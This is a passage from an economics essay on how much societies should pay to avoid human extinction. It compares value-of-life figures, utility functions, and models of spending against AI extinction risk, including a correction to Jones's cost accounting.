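| 10^(−8) | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |

The top row is roughly the yearly probability of the very large asteroid impact that Weitzman compares with climate change. US consumption per person is about $60,000 a year, so with a λ of 100 the average American would pay six cents to remove that risk for a year.

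Only the product qλ matters, so a tenfold error in λ, the value placed on avoiding ruin, has the same effect as a tenfold error in q, the probability of ruin. Weitzman thinks λ can be known to within about an order of magnitude at best. He regards 100 as a rough figure for an individual life and expects the value of a civilisation, or of life on Earth, to be much higher. He uses 1,000 to illustrate this higher value, but the figure does not come from data. For a 10% risk, the choice between 100 and 1,000 hardly affects willingness to pay, since both justify giving up nearly everything for the period. For a 0.1% risk, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 increases willingness to pay from a large tax to half of all consumption.

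These figures are upper limits. How much a government should spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which is the subject of Jones's later model of AI risk.

A finite price for removing a risk also doesn't guarantee a finite price for accepting one. With η = 2, utility cannot rise above 1 + λ however rich a person becomes, so no amount of extra consumption can make up for a probability of death above 1/(1 + λ), which is about 1% when λ is 100. Someone with this utility function would pay half of a year's consumption to remove a 1% risk of death, but would not accept a 2% risk for any amount of extra consumption that year.

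### One year's consumption or a lifetime's

A λ of 100 means 100 times one year's consumption, so the percentages in the table, including Weitzman's 83%, are shares of a single year's consumption. If people pay over a longer period, λ has to be a multiple of their consumption over that period, so it is smaller. It is 10 over ten years and 2.5 over 40 remaining years of life.

| Years of payment | λ for that period | Share given up for a 0.1% risk | For a 1% risk | For a 10% risk |
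|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.5 | 0.25% | 2.4% | 20% |

Spreading the payment over more years lowers the yearly share but raises the total. To remove a 1% risk, a person would give up half a year's consumption if they had to pay in a single year, but a total of 0.91 of a year's consumption over ten years, or 0.98 over 40. Each dollar given up hurts less when the yearly cut is smaller, so people are willing to give up more in total. Weitzman's 83% in a single year becomes 33% a year for ten years, or 11% a year for 40.

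If people could enjoy their compensation over 40 years, the highest risk of death they could in principle accept would also rise, from 1% to 29%.

These figures ignore discounting. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026), which sets out the values that the US Department of Health and Human Services uses, puts the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old American at 40.7 years. Discounting at 3% a year reduces this to the equivalent of 23.1 years. A λ of 100 is then about 4.3 times the person's remaining consumption.

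How long people should pay depends on how long they have to act. If a catastrophe may happen within ten years, money spent after that may come too late to prevent it. An individual can borrow to pay for an urgent operation. The world as a whole has nobody to borrow from, but it can cut investment to pay for prevention.

The probability must also cover the same period as the payment. The US judge and legal scholar Richard Posner makes this point about tsunamis in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), where he compares the yearly cost of protection with yearly expected losses, not total ones. A 1% risk of extinction in each of the next ten years adds up to nearly 10%. With a λ of 100, people would pay about 50% of consumption in each of those years to remove the ten-year risk, just as they would pay about 50% of one year's consumption to remove one year's risk. Comparing a ten-year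 probability with a one-year payment, or the reverse, gives a very different answer.

### The price of death in Millner's function

Millner's HARA function also contains a price of death, provided that zero consumption means death. As before, λ is the utility lost in death divided by marginal utility today:

λ = [U(1) − U(0)]/U′(1)

With η = 4, ν = 1 and ζ = −1, U(0) is −1, U(1) is −0.512 and U′(1) is 0.307, which gives a λ of about 1.6. The table shows this λ, and those for other values of ν, in dollars, assuming consumption of $60,000 a year.

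| ν | λ | VSL if consumption means one year's | VSL if consumption means 40 years' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | $95,000 | $3.8 million |
| 0.25 | 4.7 | $280,000 | $11 million |
| 0.1 | 20 | $1.2 million | $47 million |
| 0.01 | 6,100 | $370 million | $15 billion |
| 0.001 | 5.3 million | $320 billion | $13 trillion |

US agencies currently use a value of a statistical life of about $14 million. If consumption means one year's consumption, a ν of 1 is far too high, because it values a life at 19 months' consumption. A λ of 100 requires a ν of about 0.047. This weakens Millner's reply to the charge that bounds are arbitrary, because his reply relied on the stochastic discount factor being about 1 when ν is 1 or more. With the same fat-tailed distribution and a ν of 0.047, the factor is about 170.

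If consumption is measured over the rest of a person's life, a ν of 1 gives $3.8 million, which is low but not absurd. A ν of 0.25 gives $11 million, close to the official figures, and also makes relative risk aversion today equal to 2. One HARA function can therefore fit both ordinary attitudes to risk and the value of life, as long as the catastrophe and the payments to prevent it both last for the rest of people's lives. The function is wrong if the money has to come out of a single year.

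### Official prices and a price for the whole human race

The Department of Health and Human Services' central value of a statistical life for 2026 is $14.1 million, and Kearsley gives a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has since updated, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives a default of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or roughly $12 million in 2025 dollars.

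If consumption is $60,000 a year, the health department's range implies a λ between 110 and 360, with a central value of 235. Weitzman's value of 100 is now slightly below that range.

Agencies do not always use these values. In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics that it would still consider lives saved, according to ABC News (2026). The agency's stated reason was that its earlier figures had given false precision about the uncertain benefits of cleaner air, so the decision has little bearing on the VSL itself.

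A cap based on the American VSL may not suit the whole world. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, stress that the VSL depends on income and that low- and middle-income countries need more research. Suppose λ is 100 for an average American, and someone else consumes a tenth as much. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, as the US health department assumes for future years, the poorer person's λ is also 100. Estimates that compare people with different incomes often find that the VSL rises more slowly, roughly with the square root of income, which would make the poorer person's λ about 320. In Weitzman's utility function with η = 2, the VSL rises with about the square of income, which makes the poorer person's λ 9. Weitzman chose D so that the function would match the American VSL, but the function seems to get the effect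 of income wrong.

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner put "the cost of extinction of the human race" at $600 trillion. A hostile review in Mises Daily quotes the figure as a reductio ad absurdum of the entire method. The figure was about 14 times world output at the time, or less than $100,000 per person. It corresponds to a λ of about 14, well below Weitzman's 100.

Posner's figure for extinction also conflicts with another of his estimates. In a talk covered by Reason, he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. By these figures, the plague would cost more than the extinction of everyone, Americans included. At $7 million each, the lives of the 6.4 billion people then alive would have come to about $45 quadrillion, 75 times his figure for extinction.

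Counting future people affects the price of extinction much more than the choice of VSL does. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes a calculation that values each life at only $50,000 but counts 3 quadrillion future people, which puts the price of extinction at $150 quintillion. On that basis the journalist Bryan Walsh concluded that spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence would make economic sense. RealClearScience calls this preposterous, because it is more than nine times the value of the global economy. The mistake is to multiply the price by the probability without limiting the result to what people can pay. The formula for w includes that limit, so if qλ is 9, willingness to pay is 90% of consumption, which is enormous but possible.

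### Martin and Pindyck on lost lives

In most economic models of catastrophe, everyone consumes less but no one dies. Pindyck and the economist Ian Martin model mass death directly in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), with pandemics as their main case.

They start from a person with wealth w, who has utility u(w) if alive and v(w) if dead. The second term can be above the utility of losing everything, because the dead leave their wealth to others. For small risks, the VSL is the gap between u(w) and v(w) divided by marginal utility. Martin and Pindyck set the VSL at s times lifetime consumption and show that a death then causes the same loss as a fall in consumption to a fraction ε of its former level:

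ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(−1/(η−1))

This is Weitzman's D(λ) with s in place of λ, except that s is a multiple of lifetime consumption and λ is a multiple of yearly consumption. Martin and Pindyck take estimates of the VSL to be between 3 and 10 times lifetime consumption and use 7. They count a lifetime as 40 years, so their 7 corresponds to 280 on Weitzman's scale.

With η = 2, ε is one eighth, and death counts as an 88% fall in consumption. With η = 3, which Martin and Pindyck use for their main results, ε is about a quarter. That makes death about as bad as living on 25% of normal consumption, which they write is "far preferable to death" for most people. For life at a tenth of normal consumption to be better than death, s, the VSL in lifetimes' consumption, would have to be above 50 when η is 3, or above 9 when η is 2. Many people live on less than a tenth of what Americans consume and plainly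 want to go on living. Either a VSL of 7 lifetimes' consumption is too low, or marginal utility rises less steeply near zero than CRRA utility implies, as it does under HARA utility.

In the milder scenario, pandemics occur every 50 years and kill 4% of the population, on average, which is about the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States. Society would permanently give up around 10% of consumption to remove this risk. If pandemics are twice as frequent and economic disasters are also more damaging, the figure is 18%. Cutting s from 7 to 3 roughly halves both percentages.

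Part of the willingness to pay comes from the background risk of economic disasters. An earlier paper, *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015), explains why. Suppose a catastrophe is certain to halve future consumption unless society prevents it. With η = 2, people would give up 33% of consumption now and in the future to prevent it. If a second catastrophe like it is also coming, they would give up 40% to prevent either one alone, because the other makes them poorer and each remaining unit of consumption more valuable. Yet they would give up only 60% to prevent both. If each costs 35% to prevent, the best policy is to prevent one and accept the other. So even if people would pay a lot to prevent extinction by AI, deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of what other disasters cost to prevent.

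Martin and Pindyck do not apply their model to extinction, but their formula can cover it because total welfare in the model depends only on the expected number of survivors. Their milder pandemic scenario kills an average of 0.08% of the population a year, so the model gives the same 10% for removing a yearly 1-in-1,250 chance that everyone dies. With s = 7, η = 3 and no economic disasters in the background, removing a yearly 0.1% chance of extinction justifies permanently giving up about 8% of consumption, and removing a yearly 1% chance justifies giving up about 37%. The model counts the descendants that the victims would have had, but it discounts the future heavily, at 5% a year.

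The same feature makes 1% of people dying for certain as bad, in the model, as a 1% chance of everyone dying. Many people will find that hard to accept, since only the second can end human history. Another difficulty is that the utility of the dead, v(w), partly represents wealth that passes to the living, and after extinction nobody is left to inherit it. This alone makes a VSL taken from ordinary deaths somewhat too low for extinction.

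### Small private risks and one large shared risk

The main objection to all these figures is that they come from small risks to separate individuals. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh says that standard economic tools suit marginal changes and risks that people can price. He adds that if we abandoned cost–benefit analysis for extinction, we would lose a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss. The objection combines two concerns that have different answers. The figures may not apply to large probabilities of death, and they may not apply when everyone dies together.

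The EPA says its regulations typically reduce a person's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. Martin and Pindyck defend their use of the VSL by arguing that even a severe pandemic is unlikely to kill any particular person. That defence does not apply to a 10% risk of extinction, which is a 10% risk of death for each person alive.

People may be willing to pay less per unit of risk to avoid certain death than to avoid a small risk, although a common assumption is that they would pay much more. From data on health and health insurance spending, Julien Hugonnier and colleagues estimated a VSL of $8.4 million but a willingness to pay of only $447,000 to avoid certain death. Such a gap is possible because nobody can pay more than they have, whereas the VSL multiplies a small payment by a very large number. In a 2019 draft of *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck expected people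 to pay "much more than the VSL" to avoid certain death. In the 2020 version, they wrote only that people might, and they cited the work by Hugonnier and colleagues.

What economists call the "dead anyway" effect does raise the VSL, because a person who will probably die anyway has less reason to save money. But if money is worthless to the dead, a 10% background risk of death raises the VSL by only about 11%.

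The formula for w already allows for limited budgets, because it uses the VSL to place the floor and then follows the utility function up to larger sacrifices. The difficulty is that the result depends on the shape of the function, which data on small risks do not reveal. For any η above 1, the general formula is

w = 1 − [1 + (η − 1)qλ]^(−1/(η−1))

With a λ of 100 and a 0.1% risk, w is 9.3% if η is 1.5 and 8.4% if η is 4, so η hardly matters. The two figures are 56% and 37% for a 1% risk, and 97% and 68% for a 10% risk. Stronger risk aversion (a higher η) lowers willingness to pay here because it makes giving up consumption more painful, while the VSL fixes how bad death is. The VSL is thus a good guide to what people would pay to avoid a 0.1% risk and a rough guide for a 1% risk, but for a 10% risk it shows little more than that they would pay a great deal.

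Few people care only about their own survival. Those who do have no reason to pay more or less for protection when everyone would die together. The EPA notes that in many studies people pay more when a measure also protects others, and it suggests that this may matter for risks that everyone faces in common. Paying to prevent extinction protects everyone, whereas buying a safer car mainly protects the buyer's own family.

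Economists cannot add all of people's concern for others' safety to the total. If I care about my neighbour's welfare as a whole, I should also mind that my neighbour has to pay for the policy, and that roughly cancels the value I place on the neighbour's added safety. The amount I would pay for my neighbour's safety counts in full only if I care about that safety more than about what the neighbour could buy with the money. People may also value the survival of humanity apart from anyone's safety, and a value of a statistical life (VSL) estimated from ordinary risks leaves that out.

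Martin and Pindyck add up VSLs of $9 million to $10 million for all Americans and get about $3,000 trillion. This is nearly four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years, which is roughly $800 trillion. They conclude that such sums overstate what society would pay. They are right when death is certain, but the problem is much smaller for a 1% risk. One percent of $3,000 trillion is $30 trillion, which is more than a year's output but less than 4% of 40 years' output, so the country could pay it over 40 years.

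The shared nature of extinction is therefore mostly a reason for a higher cap, while the size of the risk makes any single figure less reliable. An official VSL is a reasonable starting point for estimating what people alive today would pay to save their own lives. Weitzman's belief that the right λ is much larger depends on losses that nobody has priced, such as that of a civilisation or of future generations.

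### Evidence that would narrow the range

None of the estimates above comes from a survey of what people would pay to reduce the risk of human extinction, and no such survey seems to have played a part in this debate. A useful survey would state how many years the payments last, since the answer depends heavily on that. It would ask some people about a 0.1% risk of dying alone and others about a 0.1% risk that everyone dies. The difference between their answers would measure how far the ordinary VSL falls short. The survey would also vary the probability. If people offered the same amount to remove a 0.1% risk and a 1% risk, their answers would show general concern about extinction but would not help estimate λ.

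Real choices involving larger risks would test the shape of the utility function. Patients sometimes choose between operations with different costs and with risks of death that differ by several percentage points. Soldiers also face such choices. Michael Greenstone and colleagues, whom Martin and Pindyck cite, inferred a VSL of $3 million to $4 million from soldiers' decisions to re-enlist, compared with $9 million to $13 million in studies of car safety and civilian jobs. But soldiers may be unusually willing to take risks, so their lower VSL doesn't show that the price per unit of risk falls as the danger grows.

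For a worldwide cap, the most useful evidence would probably come from poorer countries. Better estimates of how the VSL changes with income would help decide between a λ of 9 and a λ of 320 for a person with a tenth of American consumption. They would also show how people value their lives at consumption levels that are worse than death under Martin and Pindyck's calibration of CRRA utility.

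## The view that a finite price still justifies large spending against AI extinction

A finite price on extinction can still be very high. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's US output per person (about $85,000). The economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from this calculation in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* and concludes that society should spend a sizeable share of GDP on reducing the risk of extinction by AI, even if people care only about themselves. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity, although he does not suggest that 4% was the right amount.

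### Ordinary government cost–benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make a similar argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024). As Jones summarises it, they argue that standard cost–benefit analysis can justify large spending on extinction risks while giving future generations no weight, so people who want more spending don't need to appeal, as they often do, to the trillions of people who might live in the future.

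To value a reduction in risk, a US agency multiplies the reduction in each person's risk by the number of people and by the VSL. Multiplying 340 million Americans by the official VSL of $14.1 million gives about $4,800 trillion. Cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is then worth $4.8 trillion, or about a sixth of a year's GDP. A $10 billion programme passes a cost-benefit test if it lowers the probability by 1 in 480,000.

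This calculation avoids several of the difficulties with λ. Each policy changes a person's risk only slightly, and economists estimated the VSL for small changes of this kind. Nobody has to decide what a civilisation is worth or what people would pay to remove the whole risk at once.

But someone still has to show that the programme lowers the probability by 1 in 480,000. An air pollution regulator can compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities. No similar record exists for extinction, so the estimate of effectiveness has to come from judgement.

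### Jones's model of mitigation spending

Jones includes effectiveness in his model explicitly. AI poses a single risk of extinction, which society faces at the end of a ten-year period. During those ten years, society spends a share x of GDP on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes it. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on removing it. In his main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. The first year's GDP therefore cuts the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.75%, a second cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of money cuts it below 0.5%.

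Jones uses CRRA utility with η = 2 and values a life at $10 million, or 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the risk arrives, and Jones discounts the future at 1% a year. Survival is then worth about 122 years of consumption. Society should keep raising x until the last unit of consumption it gives up is worth as much as the risk that unit removes. In the model, this happens when

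e^(αx) = αφδ₀V(1 − x)²

where V is the value of survival (122) and α is 6.9. Both sides are about 3 when x is 15.8%, which is Jones's answer for the main case. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
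| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, and are as numerous as the present population | 29.5% |

Since all these assumptions are uncertain, Jones also runs 10 million simulations that draw them at random. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2%, the removable fraction from 0 to 1, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

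| | Main simulations | Future people count | Initial risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations in which spending nothing is best | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations in which spending at least 1% of GDP is best | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

In the published version of the paper (2025), Jones also concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even with no weight on future generations.

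Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. By Jones's approximate test, society should spend nothing if the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years in the period, and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It drops below 1 if spending is a fifth as effective, if the removable fraction is a fifth as large, or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

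### Ten years of costs

The factor of 10 in this test is a mistake in Jones's January 2025 draft. The draft counts ten years of spending a given share of GDP when it calculates how much risk the money removes, but only one year when it compares the cost with the value of a life, so it understates the cost tenfold.

In the main case, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and, by Jones's formula, cuts the probability of extinction from 1% to about 0.67%. With survival worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years' GDP, a quarter of what it costs. Even eliminating all the risk that spending can remove would be worth only 0.6 years' GDP.

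Counting the costs in full means dividing the right-hand side of the equation by ten. In the main case, the first dollar of spending then brings a benefit of only 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3% if the initial risk is 5% and 15.8% if it is 10%, the same shares that Jones gives for risks of 0.5% and 1%.

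The same correction raises the share of the main simulations in which spending nothing would be best from a third in the draft to more than four-fifths. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, spending something would be best in about half of the simulations. Jones's strong conclusion therefore holds for people who accept the 5% or 10% risk that was the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers, but not for those who accept the 1% he calls conservative.

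The result also depends on the assumption that early spending is only slightly more effective than later spending. In the main case, spending 1% of a year's GDP, or about $300 billion, lowers the probability of extinction by only 1 in 29,000. If this sum instead removed a tenth of the removable risk, the benefit would be six times the cost, even with an initial risk of 1%. The first projects in a neglected field may well be that much better than the average one. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) cites an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Cheap improvements may therefore still be available, but nobody has measured how much risk they would remove.

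### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Society could also avoid the risk by not building the technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the growth AI might bring. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the trade-off.

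A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per person. A 1% risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth.

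How soon that happens depends on η. Under logarithmic utility (η = 1), the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it goes from 6 to 10 only once consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With η = 2, the value is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

| η | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
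|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, it costs 12% of consumption from the start, and none of these utility functions justifies ever using the AI.

Poorer people would accept more risk in this model. With η = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. Jones concludes that rich and poor people may disagree sharply about AI. But this conclusion depends on the same steep effect of income that looked doubtful in Weitzman's utility function. If the VSL rises more slowly than income, a poor person's life is worth more years of consumption than a rich person's, and poorer people would accept less risk.

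In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, or consumption becomes unlimited at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that is worth accepting.

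| η | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

### A ceiling on the benefits of AI

With η = 2, going from 10% growth to unlimited consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, because CRRA utility has a ceiling whenever η is above 1. This ceiling played little part in the debate about the dismal theorem, which concerned the harm from very low consumption. Burning fossil fuels makes the economy only moderately richer, so utility at enormously high consumption hardly matters to that debate. It matters a great deal for AI, because the technology that might kill everyone might also make everyone far richer.

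Under Weitzman's utility function with η = 2 and λ = 100, no amount of extra consumption makes up for a risk of death above 1/101, or about 1%. The same limit applies to a gamble on AI, because unlimited consumption would add only one unit to today's utility of 100, while extinction would take away all 100. For other values of η above 1, the largest acceptable risk is 1/(1 + (η − 1)λ). With λ = 100, that is 2% if η is 1.5 and 0.5% if η is 3. With η = 2 and λ = 1,000, Weitzman's illustrative figure for a civilisation, the largest acceptable risk is 0.1%.

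These limits apply only to unlimited consumption that lasts a single year, since λ here is a multiple of yearly consumption. If the unlimited consumption is permanent, the limit depends on the value of each year of life relative to that year's consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* this ratio is 6, which gives a limit of 1/7, or 14%. Ordinary growth would have provided part of the gain anyway, and allowing for that halves the limit to the 7.1% in the table. For the limit on permanent benefits to be as low as 1%, a year of human survival would have to be worth a hundred years' consumption.

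Millner's HARA function has a similar ceiling. The values that fit both ordinary attitudes to risk and the VSL over a lifetime are η = 4 and ν = 0.25. With these values, utility is −64 at zero consumption, −8 at today's consumption and 0 at the ceiling, so unlimited consumption justifies an extinction risk of at most 12.5%.

Bounding utility only from below gives no such protection. Under logarithmic utility, with death at 0 and a year of life worth six years' consumption, utility is 6 + ln C, where C is consumption relative to today's level. A 400-fold rise in consumption doubles utility and so justifies a 50% risk of extinction. Unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certainty, which Jones finds unappealing. A lower bound solves the problem of Nordhaus's asteroid, but on its own it allows a St. Petersburg problem in the opposite direction, in which society risks its survival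 for a chance at enormous wealth.

The ceiling also limits how much AI-driven growth adds to the loss from extinction. With η = 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption at today's level, a year in the richest possible future is only a sixth better than a year now. The expectation that AI will make people rich is therefore a weak reason either to take the risk or to spend more on reducing it.

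Longer lives are a much stronger reason to accept extinction risk, because they add years instead of making each year slightly better. If people live twice as long, total utility can roughly double, whatever the ceiling on utility in a single year. In a simple case Jones describes, with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Caring more about the distant future makes this effect stronger. When Jones lowers the discount rate and leaves mortality unchanged, the acceptable risk with η = 2 and unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. When AI also halves the death rate, the same cut in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The birth rate stays the same in this example, so with fewer deaths the population grows faster forever.

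These large figures compare using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that waiting until the risk is lower might be better. Halving a 1% death rate would save one person in 200 each year, so about 5% of the population would die because of a ten-year delay. If we leave growth aside and, like Jones, treat 5% of people dying as equivalent to a 5% chance of everyone dying, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about five percentage points. Longer lives are therefore a good argument against giving up AI altogether, but a much weaker one against delaying it.

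### The risk a planner would tolerate

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question about a wider range of dangers, in a paper that they revised in April 2026. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than humans. The first branch of their model is whether such AI arrives, with probability p₁, and the second is whether it takes over the most important decisions, with probability p₂. After a takeover, its goals may conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃). If they do not, the AI may still be impossible to correct when a conflict appears later (p₄). The probability of doom is

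p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, it is 19%. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk a planner who cares about human welfare would accept, rather than estimating the true value. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover and between 5% and 40% after one.

In their preferred case, η is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and growth after a takeover is 30%. The planner accepts an immediate risk of extinction only below 0.28%. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner accepts the AI only if at least 196 years pass first. If the danger keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts the AI.

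The 0.28% figure is far stricter than any in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and the ceiling on utility explains only part of the difference. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of death equal to that of a minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. For a person who consumes $47,000 a year, living on one dollar a year would be as good as being dead, and two dollars would be better. This assumption makes life extremely valuable compared with consumption, especially when η is high.

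| η | Value of a year of life that their results imply, in years of consumption | Largest immediate risk they accept | Largest risk if a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

In their preferred case, 40 years of life would be worth around $800 million, roughly 60 times the official VSL. If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption and nothing else changes, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to 16%. A higher η still makes the planner more cautious, but most of the extreme caution comes from where they set the floor. Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary bounds applies here too, but in this setting VSL data can narrow the choice considerably.

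Growiec and Prettner also estimate what the planner would pay to remove the risk, using η = 1, which implies a more reasonable value of life. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. Because the economy is growing at 30% a year, people would again consume as much as they do today after about seven years, and they would soon be far richer. The 87.5% is what the planner would pay for a safe boom instead of a risky one, so it does not show what people would pay out of today's income.

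They add that even at the very low risk suggested by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption. But their calculation assumes that a takeover has happened, then combines a 1% chance of misaligned goals with a 1% chance of uncorrectable goals, for a total risk of about 2%. LeCun puts the overall risk below 0.01%, and their scenario for his view reaches that number by putting the probability of a takeover at only 1%. At an overall risk of 0.01%, in their preferred case for growth and discounting, the planner would give up about 0.14% of consumption, which is still far more than $50 million a year.

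### A richer society buys more safety

A ceiling on utility has a different effect when society can adjust its spending on safety over time. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a planner who chooses how much of a growing economy's potential output to consume. Technology A grows at a constant rate, and society consumes a fraction x of what technology makes possible, so consumption is Ax. It gives up the rest for safety, for example through bans on dangerous products or by monitoring for new diseases. The yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to

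A^α x^β

where β is greater than α, and both are positive. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same, but society can offset the added danger without consuming less than before.

When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the future is worth comparatively little, so the planner gives up nothing for safety and the risk rises. Once people are richer, extra consumption matters less, so the planner starts to sacrifice it for safety and the yearly risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

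Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on η. If η is above 1, the value of the future approaches a ceiling while the value of extra consumption keeps shrinking, so society puts more and more of its growth into safety. The yearly risk eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has a positive chance of surviving indefinitely. If η is 1, the risk falls only in inverse proportion to time, and if η is below 1, it settles at a constant level. In both cases a catastrophe is eventually certain, even under the planner's optimal policy.

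In the numerical example, η is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2, and technology grows at 2% a year. In the long run, the fraction of potential output that people consume falls by 1.2% a year, actual consumption grows by 0.8% a year, and the yearly risk falls by 0.4% a year. If the yearly risk is 0.1% today, the probability of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ahead ten years in technology would raise that probability by about 0.7 percentage points, because society would skip ten years of danger.

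This last result seems to contradict *The A.I. Dilemma*, where faster growth always brings more risk. The two models differ in what happens if technology stands still. In Jones's model, a society that stops is perfectly safe. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, existing technology keeps endangering everyone, so stopping makes a catastrophe inevitable. Jones's assumption fits a danger that comes only from building a new kind of AI, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fits nuclear weapons, which remain dangerous after their invention.

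Trammell and Aschenbrenner also examine risks that come from developing technology, and find that faster growth may then raise or lower the total risk. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, they state more generally that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

Their optimism also requires a planner who actually buys the safety a rich society should want. They cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on such risks, even at an ordinary discount rate. If governments keep underspending as the economy grows, a ceiling on utility makes safety more worthwhile but doesn't ensure that anyone pays for it.

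### Whether extinction risk weakens the case for preventing it

Growiec and Prettner (2025) give another reason to doubt that high risk leads to high spending. In *The Paradox of Doom*, they argue that when people recognise a greater risk of extinction, they become more impatient and have less incentive to invest in preventing it.

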